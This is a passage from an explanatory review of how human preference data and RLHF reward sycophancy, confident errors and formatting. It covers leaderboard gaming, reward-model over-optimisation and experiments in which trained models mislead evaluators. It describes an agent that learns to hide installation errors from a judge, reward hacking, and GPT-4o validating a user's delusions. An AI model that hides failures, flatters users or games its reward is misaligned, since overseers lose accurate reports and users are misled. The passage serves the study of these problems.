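This analysis did not separate agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made that distinction in three sets of human comparisons. A language model rated each reply's agreement with the user from 0 to 6 and judged whether the user's claim was valid. In tests, the model had matched human judgements about 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus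 the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Equally agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 39.6% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 69.8% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The effect in HH-RLHF is therefore similar in size to the one Sharma and colleagues found, but much of it comes from cases where the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most strongly when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships.

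The datasets may differ because of who the raters were and what the researchers asked them to do. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages. HH-RLHF's crowd workers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these raters may have thought more about values and less about their personal tastes. The comparison can't confirm this, because the prompts and models also differed.

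Sharma and colleagues tested directly whether people prefer a false reply to a true one. They collected 266 misconceptions, from "coronavirus was caused by 5G" to the more believable "the spiciest part of a chili pepper is the seeds". For each, they compared a correction with a false reply that agreed with the user. To make the false reply persuasive, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

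The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, trained on human and AI judgements, preferred a false reply that agreed with a user's misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake to the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the false reply 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging somebody else's conversation, so flattery is an unlikely explanation for their mistakes. They also had no internet access, and the false replies probably convinced them.

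People may judge replies about their own behaviour partly by whether the reply takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants rated replies that took their side about 9 to 15% higher in quality than replies that disapproved of their actions. They also trusted the agreeable chatbot more, and often described it as "objective" or "fair".

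In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and this had no significant effect on its quality rating. So participants seem to have rewarded the verdict rather than a friendly tone. But none of the replies was neutral, and nobody had established who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had good reason to reject the criticism.

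People may also reward agreement only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. The default version had no special instructions, another had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and two had instructions to be sycophantic, one more strongly than the other. On a five-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 3.76 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the default. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default, which already agreed with users' stated opinions more than 70% of the time in separate tests.

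When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version gave the correct final answer to 82% of questions, compared with 60% for the version without instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic one. But Naveed and Fain measured this on a different task from the ratings, and their policy questions had no correct answers, so the result doesn't show that participants preferred false statements. It also doesn't separate disagreement from the way the model expressed it.

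Raters' liking for agreement may not be the main reason that chatbots are sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that in three open models, most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training began.

### Confidence and factual errors

A confident tone can make factual errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different styles, such as cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers marked whether each text contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused the request.

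| Style | Crowd workers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers missed about 43% of the faulty texts in the cautious style, 79% in the normal style and 91% in the assertive style. These are minimum estimates of the false acceptance rate because they assume that every error the workers reported was real. The cautious texts had fewer errors than the normal ones, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the workers reported more errors in them.

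The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three texts. They also knew what they were testing and did not consider their own marks strictly unbiased. Still, crowd workers reported fewer errors in texts that other raters had judged more assertive, whether or not the model was given a style instruction.

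Hosking and colleagues told the crowd workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but paid them a flat 60 pence for each pair of texts. They suspect that raters form a general impression early and let it influence their other judgements. To test this, they sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the question.

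A separate group of raters gave texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered this score the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. This may partly reflect what raters value, but they also can't penalise an error they haven't noticed. Overall scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so this figure doesn't measure how much the tone itself affected the scores.

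### Arguments without new evidence

An argument can also change raters' minds without giving them any new facts. Palta and colleagues reported in October 2025 that, across 3,000 ratings of answers to everyday questions, one-sided arguments removed most or all of the standard answers' advantage over wrong ones.

Balanced arguments still made raters less able to tell the two kinds of answer apart. With both arguments, the standard answers' lead was about 1.0 points on the social questions, compared with 1.8 without an argument. On the common-sense questions, it fell from 1.9 to 1.5. Most of this drop occurred because the standard answers started near the top of the scale, so the argument against them had more room to lower their ratings.

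The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the change could reflect differences between the two groups of raters. Those differences are unlikely to explain all of it, because arguments for and against the same wrong answers moved ratings in opposite directions. Arguments in favour of wrong answers also swayed the 17 language models that rated the same material, raising their ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, about twice as much as for people. Replacing human raters with AI judges might therefore not solve the problem.

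### How preference leaderboards work

The best-known public collection of human preferences is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which prevents voters from favouring a famous company. The prompts are ones that people actually wanted to ask, but nobody checks whether the winning answer is correct.

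The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, the formula developers also use to train reward models, though the scale is different. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes that are not ties, and one with a 400-point lead should win 91%. The ratings are those that best fit all the votes together, so two models can be compared even if they were never paired in a vote.

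The French government runs a similar site called Compar:IA. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 of its votes on French conversations, covering 116 models. The study estimated how much a voter's odds of choosing an answer rose when it exceeded its rival on some feature by one standard deviation (a measure of how much such differences vary).

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
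|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because the features usually occur together, so analysing one feature alone attributes some of the others' effects to it. The final effects on a single vote are small. With an 11% increase in the odds, the answer with more bold text wins an otherwise even contest 52.6% of the time. The effect of bold text was also much smaller in conversations that had continued for several turns, but the length may not be the cause, because users choose whether to continue.

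*compar:IA* (2026), written by the site's developers, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully before voting and that a faster answer may seem more reliable. Asking for more careful judgement may help. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing by language models, annotators followed detailed criteria and had to justify each choice, and the longer text won only 51% of comparisons. But the texts were short, so length may have mattered less anyway.

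### What style control can remove

Style control tries to estimate how models would rank if their answers looked alike. It adds terms for presentation to the rating formula:

log-odds that A wins = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

Here β is a model's strength, each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and each γ is the estimated effect of that feature on votes. Because a model's answers vary from one prompt to the next, the analysis can compare cases where the same model used more or less bold text. It then subtracts the estimated effect from the model's rating.

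Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, a lead of about 70 points, and A's answers typically have one standard deviation more bold text. With the 11% effect from the table, style control reduces the lead to about 52 points, or an expected win rate of 57%.

Small corrections can change a ranking considerably when many models have similar ratings. On Compar:IA, adjusting for formatting alone moved a large model from the French company Mistral from third place to 24th, although the ratings before and after correlated at 0.985 across all models. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

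The adjusted ranking may not be a better guide to ability. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, and a writer who understands a subject may organise it more clearly, so subtracting the effect of length or headers can remove some real quality as well as bias. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ones measured ability better. They recommend publishing both.

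Style control also doesn't correct for anything its formula doesn't measure. A model that flatters users, agrees with their mistakes or invents convincing details keeps the votes it gains that way, unless those habits correlate with length or formatting. Adding a term for correctness would require someone to check the answers, and the site's advantage is that it can collect votes without checking them.

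### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

A high leaderboard rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to adapt their models to voters' tastes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that an experimental chat version of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. The version that people could download was different, and the experimental version gave noticeably chattier answers with many emoji.

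The platform said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. The platform also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and updated its rules. The downloadable version later entered the ranking at about 32nd place. The difference in rank can't all be attributed to style, because Meta did not publish enough about the experimental version to show what else had changed.

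Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the platform before the Llama 4 release. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and picks the one with the highest score, luck alone will make that score about two standard errors too high on average. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the platform's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. More data makes it easier to train a model on what voters like.

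The platform disputed some of the paper's figures and its simulations. It replied that all developers could submit models for testing and that it published scores only for released models. New votes after release correct for a lucky score, but not for a developer choosing the variant that voters like best for reasons other than accuracy, because voters will continue to like it. Cohere had an interest in the dispute because its models compete on the leaderboard, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

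### How often raters are right

Human preferences are still related to correctness. In 2024, the Chatbot Arena team asked graduate students to compare pairs of answers and check the facts with a search engine. Ordinary users' votes agreed with the students' verdicts 72 to 83% of the time, nearly as often as the students agreed with each other (79 to 90%). However, the comparisons were fairly easy because they set GPT-4 Turbo against clearly weaker models. Choosing correctly between two strong models may require spotting an error that only a specialist would notice.

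Hosking and colleagues cite a study in which people compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers written by humans. Although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, people still preferred them 39% of the time.

Access to evidence seems to help most when checking is easy. The InstructGPT labelers, who could compare each answer with a supplied text, rewarded a model that made up less information. The crowd workers who could have searched the web for errors in product descriptions and how-to guides still missed most of the errors. More time or better sources will therefore probably help only if raters have a reason to use them.

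Collecting more votes is a cheaper remedy, but it helps only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If five raters judge independently and each has a 70% chance of choosing the correct answer, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If a persuasive wrong answer lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that further.

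## How optimisation amplifies a bias in human judgement

Many of the biases that researchers have measured in raters' choices are modest. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, for example, people chose the more agreeable of two replies about 59% of the time. Training can still turn a modest bias into a large change in behaviour, because it pushes the policy again and again towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The argument has four premises:

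1. Judges err systematically, favouring a feature such as agreement even in wrong answers.
2. The reward model learns this error from their comparisons.
3. The policy can produce answers that exploit the error.
4. Training selects those answers over correct ones.

The first premise fails if judges' mistakes are random, since mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Even a consistent error matters only if it favours some answers over others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is wrong by the same amount for every answer. Such a reward ranks answers exactly as the true reward would, so picking the highest-scoring one does no damage.

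The second premise fails if the bias appears too rarely in the comparisons for the reward model to learn it, or if the developer corrects for it. But reward models can learn preferences nobody intended. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

The third premise fails if the policy never gives the kind of answer that exploits the error. If a model corrects a certain false belief every time, training has no answers agreeing with that belief to reinforce. The fourth fails if correct answers score even higher, perhaps because judges like agreement but dislike falsehood more. It also fails if the developer applies very little optimisation pressure. Whether biased judges produce a biased policy therefore depends on what else they reward, which answers the policy already gives and how strongly the developer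 optimises.

### The trained policy as a reweighted starting model

Shapira and colleagues turn this argument into a formula. They start from the usual objective, the average reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model, but weight the penalty by 1/β instead of β, so a large β means strong optimisation pressure.

If the policy is already the best possible one, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective. This means that r(y) − (1/β) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer y, where r is the reward, π the trained policy and π₀ the starting model. Rearranging gives

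π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z

Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, e^(βr), that grows with its reward. Z is the average weight of the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The effect on any behaviour follows directly. Let g be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. After training, the share of answers with the behaviour is the starting model's average of g · e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the original share leaves

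change in share = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers. It is positive if answers with the behaviour have a higher average weight than the others. A behaviour thus becomes more common exactly when it covaries with the weight.

For example, suppose that a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time. Agreeing answers get a reward of 1 and corrections get 0. At β = 1, each agreeing answer has a weight of e, or about 2.72, and each correction has a weight of 1. The weighted share of agreement is 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and that of correction is 0.8, so the optimised model agrees 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.8) = 40% of the time.

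| β | Weight of an agreeing answer | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 93% |

The judges' preferences are the same in every row. A reward gap of 1 means they prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 73% of the time, yet at β = 4 the model agrees in 93% of its answers. A weaker preference has a similar effect under stronger optimisation. If judges preferred agreement only 59% of the time, the gap would be about 0.36, and the model's rate of agreement would rise from 20% to 26% at β = 1 and to about 90% at β = 10.

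The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it agreed only 1% of the time, a gap of 1 would raise this to 3% at β = 1 and 7% at β = 2. Training could still make the behaviour common, but it would need stronger optimisation. If the model never agreed, the formula would keep agreement at zero.

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule:

change in share = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

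Here U is an answer's rank by reward, the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. Only the order of the rewards matters, so if every agreeing answer outscores every correction, however slightly, the system returns a correction only when all N answers are corrections. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, best-of-4 agrees 59% of the time and best-of-16 agrees 97%.

The best-of-N formula is exact when there are no ties. Real training only approximates the training formula, because developers fit reward models to limited data and usually stop before the policy reaches the optimum.

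### Why a majority of biased votes is not enough

Training may not increase agreement even when judges prefer it in most comparisons, because one strong preference can outweigh many mild ones. A gap between Bradley-Terry scores is the log-odds of a preference, so a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.4 points and a 99% preference to 4.6 points.

Suppose that nine in ten corrections are blunt, and judges prefer an agreeing answer to a blunt correction 60% of the time. The tenth explains the mistake so well that judges prefer it to an agreeing answer 99% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons with corrections. But if an agreeing answer scores 0, a blunt correction scores −0.4 and the good explanation scores 4.6, so corrections score slightly higher on average. Training at β = 1 makes the good explanation much more common, which reduces the share of agreeing answers from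 20% to 2%.

Shapira and colleagues prove the point with a different case, in which judges strongly dislike a few of the agreeing answers. Such dislike offers less protection. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of comparisons with corrections, and the tenth wins only 1%. Agreement again wins 54% of comparisons and has the lower average score. Very light training reduces agreement slightly, but at β = 1 it rises from 20% to 25%, because training drops the answers that judges dislike and keeps the other agreeing ones.

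Average scores are therefore a reliable guide only when optimisation pressure is weak. As pressure increases, the few highest-scoring answers matter more, which can also favour false answers. To adapt another of Shapira and colleagues' examples, suppose all corrections score 1 and 99% of agreeing answers score 0, but the other 1% are persuasive enough to score 5. Agreement falls from 20% to 14% at β = 0.5, but rises to 19% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2. A developer who tried only light training would conclude that it made the model less sycophantic.

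These calculations also assume that a single score for each answer can explain the judges' votes. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can explain their votes. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with inconsistent votes in which the average log-odds favour agreement but the best-fitting reward model favours correction.

### Measuring the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a doubtful suggestion or a challenge. One user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored all 128 answers. These models had different designs and about 0.4, 3 and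 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons.

On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than corrections. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" On most prompts, then, the models had learned to reward accuracy over agreement.

The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. Sycophancy increased with N on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and decreased on the rest. The theory predicts this, but the test was not very demanding, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. It mainly showed that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, although this comparison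 can't show that the reward gap was the cause.

The 30 to 40% figure is uncertain for two other reasons. The instructions to agree may have made answers more encouraging as well as more agreeable, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also contained no false belief, such as one in which the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

### A penalty for agreement

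If the reward gap causes the problem, a developer can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues propose the corrected reward

r(y) − λ · A(y)

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 otherwise, and the penalty applies only when the user's belief is false. They choose λ so that training leaves the share of agreeing answers where it started:

λ = (1/β) · log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

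If this is negative, training already reduces agreement, so λ is set to 0. In the example with a reward gap of 1, λ is 1 at any β, and agreement stays at 20%. They prove that, of all policies that don't increase agreement, this one is closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce, so it changes as little as possible of what else the model learned. It doesn't remove the sycophancy that the starting model already had, which Yang and colleagues found was most of the sycophancy in three open models.

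A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. They did not test this penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

The penalty works only if a detector can reliably identify answers that agree with the user's beliefs. This is difficult because users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse a belief through what it emphasises or leaves out. Any detector will make mistakes, and training will push the policy towards answers that agree in ways the detector misses.

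The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, because penalising agreement with a true belief makes the model less accurate. Suppose the starting model agrees with a true belief 80% of the time and the reward favours neither side. Applying a penalty of 1 by mistake would reduce agreement to 60% at β = 1. The method is therefore easiest to apply to questions with known answers, where the developer could also reward correctness directly.

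### People who rate answers to their own prompts

Another approach is to reduce the bias in the ratings. Shapira and colleagues point out that politeness or a shared false belief may lead a rater to prefer an answer that agrees with the user. Because people who rate answers to their own prompts always share the beliefs in them, the researchers conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than training on ratings from independent people.

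Nobody has tested this conjecture directly. A fair test would collect ratings of the same pairs of answers from both each prompt's author and a stranger, then train a reward model on each set. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly prefer answers that agree with their own invalid moral claims, which fits the conjecture but doesn't establish it.

OpenAI trained an April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on users' ratings of their own conversations. Lambert recounts that OpenAI released the update on 25 April and withdrew it on 28 April because it would validate almost anything. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI said that a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the main rewards. The update did well on standard benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Expert testers thought something felt off, but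 none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The case shows that training on users' approval can reward sycophancy at scale, though independent raters might have rewarded it too.

### Over-optimising a proxy

A policy can also exploit the reward model's errors in predicting human judgements. Measuring this with people would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the proxies.

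The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The researchers measured the distance d between the policy and the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: gold score = d · (u − v · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (u − v · log d)

The constants u and v depend on the proxy. If u is 1 and v is 0.2, for example, the best-of-N score peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

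Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score and reduced the decline that followed, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. The penalty for straying from the starting model did not improve the gold score at a given distance from it, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

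Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the decline. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy's score is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. A decline requires errors that are especially large among the highest-scoring answers.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen with only three possible answers. The starting model gives two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a strange one 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. If the answers have qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the strange one has the irrelevant feature, their rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.58. Average quality is 0.74 before training and rises to 0.83 at β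 = 10, as the better ordinary answer replaces the worse one. It falls to 0.49 at β = 100, because the model now gives the strange answer 69% of the time. Reward and quality are positively correlated over the starting model's answers, so the reward model would have looked useful if checked before training.

Later work found the same rise and fall in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from written rubrics. A model trained on medical questions improved on a different, harder medical test until about step 240, when it scored 31.2%. By step 600 its score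 on that test had fallen, while its score on the training measure had risen to 72%.

A decline is not inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that, depending on the proxy's errors, quality can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect reward must eventually reduce quality, and proposes tuning the strength of selection to avoid this. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar answers, where the reward model is least reliable, and found that results then kept improving as N grew. The penalty should help against strange answers like the one in the three-answer example, but probably less against sycophancy, because answers that agree with the user are familiar to the reward model.

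Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

Picking the best of many random draws helps explain why. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so each further improvement requires many more draws. Moving the policy further from the starting model, which increases K, is like choosing from more draws, but M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. Once K exceeds about log M, there are too few comparisons to guide further changes to the policy.

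By this rule, a developer with 100 times as much data should allow only slightly more divergence. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, an increase of a little over half. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M and only 57% for M. This is strong evidence of diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The researchers simulated the effect of training by reweighting a fixed set of answers, and they have not yet tested the rule with human preferences.

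In both studies, the gold model is right by definition, so the only errors are the proxy's failures to match it, and more data reduces them. But if human judges favour agreement with false beliefs, more data makes the reward model reproduce that bias more faithfully. A developer who sees quality fall during training therefore needs to know which kind of error is responsible before paying for more comparisons.

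### Judges who see only part of what happened

Even a judge who reasons well can reward the wrong behaviour if some of the evidence is missing. This matters more as language models increasingly work as agents, running commands and searching the web while the user sees only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses judges who know their view is incomplete and who therefore estimate what happened.

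In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. The judge sees only the log. The agent can add a short instruction to its install command to keep any error message out of the log. If CUDA is missing from the log, the judge can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

The driver is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Suppose that hiding a failure subtracts 1 more, and that a judge who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure.

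| What happened | True value | Value as the judge estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error in the log | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA skipped | 1 | −2 |

The judge is quite suspicious but still rates a hidden failure above a reported one, because a log without errors could mean that nothing went wrong. If the installation succeeds half the time, an agent that reports errors earns 3.5 points on average, and the judge estimates this correctly. An agent that hides errors earns only 3 on average, but the judge estimates 4.5. Training on the judge's verdicts therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. With these values, the agent would stop hiding them only if the judge thought that a log without errors meant a hidden failure more than 83% of the time.

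Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Their definition requires only that the agent's behaviour makes the judge overestimate it more and that training rewards this, whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

Too much suspicion can cause the opposite problem, called overjustification. In a second example, a successful installation normally adds nothing to the log. If the judge assumes that an empty log means the agent skipped the task, the agent learns to print a long log that the judge would rather not read. The judge is then well informed, but the agent wastes effort proving that it did the work.

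Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever the policy that looks best to the judge isn't one of the truly best policies, and the truly best policy isn't one of those that look best. They assume that the same events always produce the same observations. The proof relies on a simple identity:

estimated value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

Switching from the policy that is actually best to the one that looks best raises the estimated value and lowers the true value, so the estimated value minus the true value increases. The judge must therefore be overestimating more, underestimating less, or both. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the estimated value is the approval rate and the true value is accuracy. Overestimation is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and underestimation is the share that are correct but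 rejected.

More ratings of the same kind would not help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited comparisons. It would help if the judge knew exactly how the policy behaves. If the agent always hides its failures and never skips CUDA, a silent log means that the installation failed, and a judge who knew this would no longer be fooled. But training keeps changing the policy, so a judge's expectations can quickly become outdated.

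A developer could also build the judge's limited view into the training method. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated versions of the two examples, giving the learning system an exact description of what the judge would believe after seeing each log. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of the four, and the adjusted method found it in three. In the fourth, the judge's choices were not enough to determine what the judge wanted. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the judge's choices were ambiguous there too. Real judges' beliefs are much harder to describe than those in a simulation with a handful of outcomes, so where possible it is simpler to let the judge see the errors.

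## Whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing

In theory, training on fallible judgements can make wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues tested this directly in a study presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025, by having people check models' answers before and after RLHF. After RLHF, people approved more of the answers although accuracy hardly changed, and they accepted many more of the wrong ones. Wen and colleagues call this "unintended sophistry" because the models became better at convincing people of wrong answers without the developers aiming for it. A re-examination in 2026 found that the reading model had not been given most of what it needed to answer correctly during training, so researchers disagree about what the result implies for ordinary RLHF.

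### The experiment

In most earlier studies of misleading models, researchers had deliberately induced the behaviour by telling a model to deceive, fine-tuning it on malicious examples or giving it a reward designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether misleading answers would appear without any of this.

In the reading task, each question about a story had two possible answers, the correct one and the wrong answer that had tempted the most people. A 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers fine-tuned it on 531 examples and then trained it by reinforcement learning against one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on 8,525 human judgements of answers and arguments about such stories, and the general one on 38,716 comparisons by voters on Chatbot Arena.

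In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote solutions to algorithmic problems. Its reward was the hand-written proxy for students' judgements, which accepts any program that passes the two simplest tests.

The researchers then hired people to judge the results, 45 for the reading task and 20 for programming, and kept 35 and 10 after a trial round. They dropped people who were careless, cheated or agreed with whatever the model argued, so the remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than average. The evaluators could read the story or run the program, earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging. They stated their confidence in each answer in steps of 25%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

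The table shows the change in approval in percentage points, and shows the other rates before and after training. The false acceptance rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a difference in question difficulty can't explain the change.

| Task and reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
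| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

If accuracy did not change at all, the first two columns also show whether the extra approvals were for correct or wrong answers. In programming, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, so practically all the extra approvals were for wrong programs. With the general reward model, evaluators accepted about eight more wrong answers per hundred and one more correct answer. With the task-specific one, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers per hundred and five fewer correct ones, and their final error rate was higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

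Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators can't account for the overall rise. The programming result is statistically the weakest (p = 0.049) because it depends on only ten students. Evaluators didn't try less hard after the model was trained. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

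Wen and colleagues also trained the models on correctness and had people judge a subset of 160 questions. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less than with the other rewards, so reinforcement learning in general doesn't explain the effect. On the reading task, the model trained on correctness often gave unconvincing arguments, since it hadn't been rewarded for explaining well, and evaluators tended to mark themselves unsure.

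### How the wrong answers persuaded people

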